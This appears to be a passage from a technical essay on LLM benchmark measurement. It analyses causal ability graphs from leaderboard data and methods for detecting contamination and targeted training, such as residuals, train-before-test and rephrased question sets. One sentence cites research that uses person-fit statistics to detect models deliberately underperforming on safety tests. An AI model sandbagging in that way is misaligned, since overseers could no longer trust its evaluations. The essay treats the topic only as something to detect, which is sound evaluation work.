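The contrast between Llama and Qwen is also less informative than it looks. Qwen2.5-7B's gain from 23% to 28% is a rise of 0.26 in log-odds. The same rise would take Llama-3-8B from 5% to only 6.4%, and the researchers report no repeated runs to show whether they could detect such a small change. HCA uses accuracy rather than log-odds, so Llama's smaller weights in the causal graph could also come partly from scores near the floor.

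Better formatting could explain the whole gain in mathematics. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B originally gave 80% of its answers in a usable form, and 29% of those were correct, for a score of 23%. If fine-tuning raised the usable share to 97% and changed nothing else, the score would rise to 28%. The same relative improvement would add only about one point to Llama-3-8B's score. Jin and colleagues similarly attribute the effect to the need for correct formatting and problem interpretation, but a formatting gain would not make the model better at mathematical reasoning. Re-marking the saved answers to credit correct results in the wrong format would help separate these explanations.

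The researchers also cite the higher mathematics scores of existing instruction-tuned models, excluding those specialised in mathematics. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B average 53% on IFEval and 11% on MATH Level 5, compared with 50% and 5% in the experiment. Since the two groups follow instructions about equally well on IFEval, something else in the usual training probably raised the mathematics score.

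### What the scores cannot determine

The remaining ambiguity affects the arrows as well as the names of the abilities. In the published graph, Llama-3-8B's mathematical ability is:

mathematics = 0.06 × general ability + 0.27 × instruction following + shock

An analyst could instead define mathematical ability as this quantity minus 0.27 × instruction following. The new definition fits all the scores equally well, but it removes the arrow from instruction following to mathematics in Llama-3-8B. The MATH Level 5 score now depends directly on both abilities. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same arrow's weight falls from 0.59 to 0.32.

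Leaderboard scores alone therefore cannot show whether instruction following improves mathematical ability or the mathematics test also measures instruction following. For a given scale of the abilities, the data determine only how much the weight from instruction following to mathematical ability differs between base models. This weight is 0.32 higher in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3-8B under either definition, assuming that abilities map to scores in the same way for both models. If Qwen's mathematics scores depended more on answer format than Llama's, that difference would appear in the analysis as a stronger effect of one ability on the other.

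The route from general ability to mathematics is just as uncertain. In the published graph for Llama-3-8B, more than 90% of general ability's effect on mathematics passes through instruction following. If the analyst subtracts 2.76 × general ability from instruction following, the entire effect bypasses instruction following.

The third ability is also almost identical to one benchmark. Its weight on MATH Level 5 is 1.00, and no other benchmark has a weight above 0.04. If someone drilled a model on competition problems in the benchmark's format, the task-specific gain would appear in the analysis as better mathematical reasoning. Researchers would need a second, different mathematics benchmark to tell the two apart.

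The instruction-following measure depends partly on mathematics. It is calculated with a weight of 0.93 on IFEval, 0.77 on MATH Level 5, and small negative weights on the other four benchmarks. Suppose fine-tuning raises only the third ability, and the MATH Level 5 score rises by 10 points. If the other four scores did not change, the IFEval score would have to fall by about 8 points to keep instruction following the same.

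This could reflect how people train mathematics models more than any relation between abilities. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on mathematics sharply lowered the IFEval score, but reinforcement learning did not. If many models on the leaderboard were fine-tuned this way, that could produce the large weight on MATH Level 5.

### Fine-tuned models are not random interventions

The method treats the shocks within each base model as independent, but people choose their training data for a purpose. Someone building a chat assistant, for example, may add instruction data and mathematics problems together. Instruction following and mathematical ability would then rise together even if neither affected the other, and HCA could represent this as an arrow between them. If people who fine-tune Qwen combine the two kinds of data more often than people who fine-tune Llama, or use more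 mathematics when they do, the causal link would appear stronger in Qwen.

After adjusting for pretraining compute, Jin and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed scores by an average of +13.9 points on IFEval, +3.7 on MATH Level 5 and −4.4 on MMLU-Pro. They also warn that these are causal effects only if different base models received a similar mix of fine-tuning, an assumption they consider hard to defend. If researchers chose Qwen more often for mathematics because it responds better to that training, the estimates would be biased. Analysing base models separately avoids comparing across them, but the choice of training data is still not random.

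The hierarchy rules out the possibility that instruction following and mathematics improve each other, which mutualism allows. It also requires a causal link between every pair of abilities, although Jin and colleagues acknowledge that general ability and instruction following might be correlated without either causing the other.

### Changing the models and the benchmarks

Jin and colleagues chose the four base models partly because these models fitted the hierarchy, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it would be for models chosen in advance. They limit their causal claims to these four models. Their formula for predicting general ability from BBH explained 97% of the variance among descendants of Llama-2-7B, but did no better than a constant for those of Llama-3.2-1B.

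The result also changed when they removed badly fine-tuned models, defined as those with a lower average score than their base model. The largest inexactness rose from 0.04 to 0.13. The weight from instruction following to mathematics became −0.36 and −0.33 in the two Llama models, so the positive effect there disappeared. The weight was still higher in Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.32, and was 0.06 in Qwen2.5-14B. This is a serious problem for the claim that instruction following generally helps with mathematics, because developers care more about competent fine-tuning than about failed attempts.

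Adding Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B changed what the first ability in the graph represented, from general reasoning to a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills. This makes the general ability at the top of the hierarchy look much less secure. The weight from instruction following to mathematics stayed positive, at 0.12 to 0.19 in the three Llama models and 0.41 to 0.57 in the three Qwen models, and Jin and colleagues conclude that this link is stable across choices of base model.

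On an older version of the leaderboard, with different benchmarks, general reasoning still came before mathematics, but truthfulness now came before both. The researchers also applied HCA to three mathematics subjects from MMLU. College mathematics came first, followed by abilities that probably represented elementary and high-school mathematics. The researchers call this order counterintuitive, yet its inexactness was only 0.02, half that of the main result. Low inexactness is therefore not enough to make a causal order believable.

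The same four researchers, publishing as Zhang and colleagues, returned to leaderboard data in 2026. They cite the earlier work as evidence that a few factors summarise benchmark scores and that models with similar compute can differ widely. Their newly evaluated models include descendants of Qwen3 and Gemma-3, which did not exist when most of the original leaderboard data were collected. An analyst could test the causal graph on these models by defining the three abilities in advance and checking whether the same order fits the new families.

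## Can targeted training and contamination be detected as unexpected scores?

If a developer trains a model specifically for one benchmark, the model should score higher on it than its other results suggest. The residual is the difference between a model's score on a benchmark and the score predicted from its estimated ability. Evaluators can calculate residuals without knowing how developers trained the models, but the causes are harder to identify. A high residual might come from contamination, where the training data included the test questions, or from task exposure, where the data included only similar material. It might also come from a real skill that the other benchmarks don't require.

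### Calculating a residual

An evaluator first estimates the model's ability from the other benchmarks, leaving out the target benchmark so that drills for it cannot raise the prediction. The evaluator then converts the target score to log-odds and subtracts the predicted value:

residual = log-odds of the score − (loading × estimated ability + intercept)

A residual is surprising only if it is large relative to the standard error of the prediction. That error comes from uncertainty about the model's ability, from the limited number of test questions, and from ordinary differences between models in skills that only the target benchmark requires.

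Those ordinary differences can hide a fairly large direct effect in a single model. In the example with benchmarks A to D, the mixed recipe directly added 0.40 to D. If an evaluator estimates one model's ability as precisely as possible from A, B and C, the estimate has an error variance of 0.14. D's loading is 0.6, so 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of its variance is unrelated to the ability. The prediction of the model's score on D therefore has an error variance of 0.6² × 0.14 + 0.64 = 0.69 and a standard error of 0.83. A residual of 0.40 is about half the standard error, and nearly a third of models without the drills would have a residual at least that large.

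The average residual across many models is much more sensitive than a single model's residual. Across 100 drilled models with independent errors, the mean residual would have a standard error of 0.08, so a mean of 0.40 would be almost five standard errors above zero. Residuals are therefore better for detecting a common practice than for identifying one model that benefited from it.

### A one-billion-parameter outlier

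Some models stand out anyway. In their study of the scores that developers can attain with a given amount of compute, Zhang and colleagues describe a model called Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its scores are far above those of every other model built from Llama-3.2-1B:

| Benchmark | This model | Next best from the same base | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Attainable with 10²⁴ operations |
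|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 83% | 36% | 47 | 2.2 | 70% |
| MATH Level 5 | 48% | 8% | 40 | 2.4 | 54% |

To use 10²⁴ operations, a one-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 170 trillion tokens, more than 80 times as many as were used for Llama-2-7B. Both scores are extraordinary for a model of this size.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a broadly useful improvement usually appears in several independent derivatives of a base model, whereas an isolated spike in scores may come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked questions. They did not try to verify the cause. The model's name suggests that its maker was aiming at benchmarks but doesn't show how.

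A residual calculated from these two benchmarks alone would not reveal the anomaly. An evaluator might predict MATH Level 5 from BBH by expecting equal gains in log-odds on both. The outlier beats the next best scores by 2.2 log-odds on BBH and 2.4 on MATH Level 5, so its mathematics score is only 0.2 higher than expected. If guessing gives 25% on BBH, correcting for it widens the BBH gap to 3.0, and the mathematics score is then slightly lower than expected. The model is an outlier for its size, but its two scores are consistent with each other and would fit either a large rise in ability or heavy training for both tests.

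### A test for inflated AIME scores

Release dates can provide a comparison group that is free of contamination. Zhang and colleagues used them to look for inflated scores on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test with 30 problems, among leading models. Only models released after 6 February 2025 could have benefited from training on its problems. The researchers predicted each model's AIME score from its score on the older MATH500 benchmark and estimated how far the later models deviated:

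log-odds of AIME score = constant + slope × log-odds of MATH500 score + shift (later models only) + error

If both scores are S-shaped functions of pretraining compute, the relationship between their log-odds should be roughly linear, which is the reason for using a straight line. A positive shift means that later models do better on AIME than their MATH500 scores predict.

Across 90 models, Zhang and colleagues estimated a positive shift that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This gave no clear evidence of inflation overall but did not rule out a modest amount. If the test was two-sided and the estimate roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval would run from a little below zero to about 2.4 times the estimate. A real shift as large as the estimate would be statistically significant at the 5% level only about 30% of the time.

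The test could have detected large inflation across most of the later models, but it could easily miss a few contaminated ones. If one in ten later models had gained 1 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 73%, the average shift would be only 0.1. The researchers compared only models whose MATH500 scores fell within the range both groups covered, so the comparison excludes any later model that scored higher than every earlier one.

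MATH500 scores are also an imperfect basis for predicting AIME scores. All 90 models came out after MATH500, so any of them could have trained on its problems. If later models did so more often, their predicted AIME scores would be too high, which would hide inflation on AIME. But random error in the MATH500 scores flattens the slope, so if later models are stronger, the line predicts AIME scores that are too low for them and the shift looks too large. Even a significant shift would not have proved contamination, because newer training methods might help more with AIME problems than with the easier ones in MATH500.

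### Giving every model the same practice

Evaluators can also give models equal exposure to a task instead of trying to detect unequal exposure. Concern about unequal exposure goes back at least to GPT-3. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets and checked whether each model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. Models beat this baseline more often on datasets released before developers collected the models' training data than on datasets released afterward. The later datasets were no harder for language models fine-tuned on them.

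Li and Flanigan acknowledge that comparing dates catches most contamination but also picks up other causes of improvement. They searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models derived from LLaMA, for examples of each task. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on it. But Alpaca gained 24.2% on a dataset for which they found no examples.

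Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models' MMLU scores with their pretraining compute. Newer models seemed to score higher for the same compute. After the team adjusted for training on the test task, new and old models followed the same curve, and accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. The researchers report that apparent emergence also faded in cases that the choice of metric cannot explain.

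*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) points out that the experiment's training data for MMLU consisted largely of reading-comprehension questions, which cannot teach a model much law or biology. At least on MMLU, the newer models' advantage therefore probably came more from handling multiple-choice questions better than from knowing more.

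### Train-before-test

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended this approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They compared the results with direct evaluation, in which the models had no extra training.

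They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. They also ranked models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on ordinary text from 2025 that none of the models could have seen in pretraining.

| Measure | Direct evaluation | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
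| Average agreement between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Agreement between benchmarks and perplexity | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Variance explained by first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variance explained by first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

An average tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After equal fine-tuning, that share rose to 88%, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

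The researchers describe the table of scores as essentially rank one. If it were exactly rank one, each score would equal its benchmark's average plus a number for the model multiplied by a weight for the benchmark. The score differences between any two models would then be proportional to the benchmarks' weights, so every comparison would satisfy the proportionality condition. The researchers suggest that the extra components in direct evaluation may reflect differences in task exposure.

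A training recipe can still have task-specific effects when the first component explains 86% of the variation in scores. The largest models have 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the first component rises with pretraining compute. If a recipe changes scores much less than this difference in size does, it could act mainly through the remaining 14%. The choice of benchmarks may also have made scores agree more, since the researchers excluded six where fine-tuning had odd effects, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models.

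### Ability or potential?

Fine-tuning models equally removes an advantage from earlier practice if extra practice has diminishing returns. Suppose two models have the same ability, but one scores 0.40 higher on D because it has already done many similar exercises. If enough further practice brings both to the same level, their scores on D again reflect ability.

But the same procedure would also remove a difference in real skill if fine-tuning could teach that skill quickly. If one model had learned to read medical records in pretraining and another could learn to do so from a few thousand examples, the two would look equal after fine-tuning. A hospital that planned to use a model without further training would care about the original difference. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt acknowledge that their method measures a model's potential after adaptation, while direct evaluation shows how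 ready it is for immediate use.

Their best evidence that this potential is more than a product of the fine-tuning comes from perplexity, which they measured before fine-tuning could affect it. Among base models, perplexity predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. Among instruction-tuned models, the figure was only 0.51, which the researchers expected because instruction tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

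Fine-tuning every model on the same benchmark training questions does not solve contamination. A model that memorised the test answers in pretraining may still reproduce them after fine-tuning, and the training questions would not give other models those answers.

### Practising on the test questions without the answers

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute data can change a model's score. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a version of train-before-test that uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself.

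In the first stage, the model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format. In the second stage, it writes 32 answers to each practice question, and training rewards those that match the most common answer. This stage does not use the correct answers. Changing the first-stage question altered the MATH500 score by less than one point. To check that models were not just fitting particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, where they did almost as well.

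The procedure made model rankings agree more closely across benchmarks. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of word problems, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The procedure also removed most of the advantage of models that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The reported scores of models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27 points above the base model's, but this gap almost disappeared after all of them had the new training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept its lead.

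Their results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters are even more striking. The base model scored 0.6% on MATH500 directly and 40.5% after the procedure, while a version that others had already trained with reinforcement learning went from 50.0% to 46.3%. That drop is a sign that the two sets of scores are not fully comparable. The direct scores came from earlier papers, and Wang and Heckel limited answers to 3,072 tokens in their own evaluation. Still, evaluation differences worth a few points could not explain why the gap between the two models shrank from 49 points to 6.

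Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. During the second stage, which has 300 steps with four questions each, a base model writes 38,400 practice solutions before the test. By then, it too has had substantial reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its equal score shows that the earlier gains were easy to reproduce without correct answers, but both kinds of training might have taught the same careful reasoning. Testing the models on tasks outside mathematics, before and after the procedure, would help distinguish familiarity from a broader improvement.

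The use of majority votes supports the view that training brings out existing abilities, because a vote among a model's own answers contains no outside information about which is right. This lack of outside information also explains how the procedure can fail. On a medical diagnosis test, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases and scored 25%. Wang and Heckel also consider majority voting unsuitable for programming, where agreement among answers does not reliably indicate that they are correct.

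Training time and access to models limit the use of both versions. For one small model on GSM8K, direct evaluation took 19 minutes, the reinforcement learning stages added 107 minutes, and supervised fine-tuning added 10 hours. Some companies do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, so independent evaluators often cannot apply either version to commercial systems.

### Unusual answers to single questions

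Two models with the same total score may have answered different questions correctly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) describes person-fit statistics, which compare a model's right and wrong answers with those expected at its estimated ability. The researchers used them to look for models that deliberately underperform on safety tests. In human testing, an improbable pattern of answers can also be a sign of cheating.

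Suppose a model has an ability of 0 and answers two questions with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of −2 and 2. It has an 88% chance of answering the easy one correctly and a 12% chance of answering the hard one correctly. The probability that it gets only the easy question right is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 78%. The probability that it gets only the hard one right is 0.12 × 0.12, or about 1.4%, even though both patterns give a score of one out of two. A model that often missed easy questions but got hard ones right might have seen the answers to some of the hard questions.

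This check works best when contamination is partial. If a model has memorised every answer, it gets everything right, just as a very able model would.

Mislabelled questions offer a more telling check, because greater ability should usually make a model less likely to give the wrong answer marked as correct. Land and Bikel examined six reward models, which developers train to judge other models' answers, on questions that their analysis had flagged as mislabelled. One model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers, a gap that higher general ability cannot easily explain.

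Even here, the cause remains uncertain. Skywork's training data included 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, which overlap with the sources of these benchmarks. Land and Bikel suggest accidental contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark, but say it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone. The model could also have learned the flawed labelling rule from similar data without seeing the test questions.

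They also estimated each model's ability separately on different parts of the benchmarks. Reward models did better than their own average at choosing between responses and worse on factual questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 units of ability. Specialisation would produce this pattern, so a moderate deviation of this kind is weak evidence of anything improper.

Scoring rules can cause odd patterns too. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BBH questions. They extended item response theory by placing models and questions on a two-dimensional map:

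log-odds of a correct answer = overall performance + easiness − distance between model and question

The map places questions close together when the same models do unexpectedly well on them. In a task about following directions, the questions formed two groups, 145 with the answer "No" and 105 with the answer "Yes", perhaps because some models give one answer more often than the other.

The letter of the correct option had similar effects. Two models derived from Mistral-7B differed by four correct answers on 250 questions about humorous names, but one was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. Another pair had totals 14 answers apart, but excluding the estimated effect of the answer categories moved one model up the ranking and the other down, each by hundreds of places.

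An evaluator looking for contamination could mistake these patterns for signs of leaked answers. Luo and colleagues found that the grouping was weaker when they scored the text of each option instead of its letter, so rescoring the questions this way is a useful check. Changing the order of the options would be another.

### New versions of old tests

Researchers can test for memorised answers more directly by writing new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) presents GSM1k, a set of new questions like those in GSM8K. A model that has learned how to solve such problems should do about equally well on both sets, while one that memorised GSM8K's answers should do worse on GSM1k.

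The new questions may also be harder, so evaluators need other models for comparison. Suppose a suspect model scores 80% on the old set and 72% on the new one, while similar models without known contamination fall from 80% to 78%. The suspect model's score drops 6 points more than theirs. With 1,000 questions in each set, its 8-point drop has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

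*ConStat* (2024) compares a model's benchmark score with its scores on rephrased questions, new synthetic questions, and a different benchmark for the same task. These comparisons help show how far a gain extends. In principle, different causes should produce these patterns:

| Cause of the gain | Rephrased questions | New questions of the same type | Another benchmark of the same skill | Unrelated benchmarks |
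|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised wording | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Memorised problems and answers | Gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Practice on the question type | Gain | Gain | Little gain | No gain |
| A narrow skill | Gain | Gain | Gain | No gain |
| General ability | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |

GSM1k tests for contamination but not for task exposure. If a developer trained a model on thousands of similar word problems, the model would do equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k without improving at anything else.

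The result depends heavily on which benchmark the evaluator chooses for comparison. *ConStat* pairs HellaSwag with LAMBADA, but in Mizrahi and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on text that resembled HellaSwag raised scores on HellaSwag and lowered them on LAMBADA. Training on such text could look like contamination even though the text included none of HellaSwag's test questions. *ConStat* also pairs ARC-Challenge with SciQ, but training for either tends to raise scores on both, which could leave almost no difference to detect.

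### False alarms and missed targets

A residual can appear without any special training if the evaluator predicts scores with the wrong curve. In the earlier example, three increasingly able models scored 50%, 88% and 98% on an easy benchmark and 2%, 12% and 50% on a hard one. A straight line through the first two models' scores predicts that the third will score 15% on the hard benchmark. It actually scores 35 points higher, although only general ability has changed. If the line is drawn through the log-odds of the scores instead, the residual is zero.

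A contaminated benchmark can also distort the ability estimate that evaluators use to judge other benchmarks. Suppose drills directly add 0.40 to both C and D. An evaluator who estimates ability from the average score on A, B and C, divided by their mean loading, would expect an extra 0.10 on D because of the drills for C, so the residual on D falls to 0.30. When the same method is applied to A, the estimate from B, C and D includes the gains from both sets of drills. A then has the largest anomaly, a residual of −0.34, even though it was not drilled.

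A model's residual also depends on how the other models were trained. If half the models on a leaderboard had drills that added 0.40 to their scores on D, regardless of their ability, the expected score on D would rise by 0.20 at every level of ability. The drilled models would then score 0.20 above expectation and the others 0.20 below. If every model had the drills, these residuals would disappear. The AIME test partly avoids this problem because the earlier models it uses could not have been trained on the new questions.

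Targeted training is hardest to detect when a model's developers targeted every benchmark. The drill recipe, for example, would leave no residual on A, B, C or D. Even if its gains were only roughly proportional to the loadings, the residuals could easily be smaller than the ordinary variation between models.

Giving every model the same fine-tuning could reveal this kind of targeting if the other models then caught up, but not if the advantage came from memorised test answers. New questions would expose memorised answers, but practice on the same types of problem might still raise scores. To test the Llama outlier, an evaluator would need unfamiliar tasks in formats that its maker could not have anticipated. If it remained far ahead of other one-billion-parameter models on those tasks, targeting BBH and MATH Level 5 would no longer adequately explain its lead.
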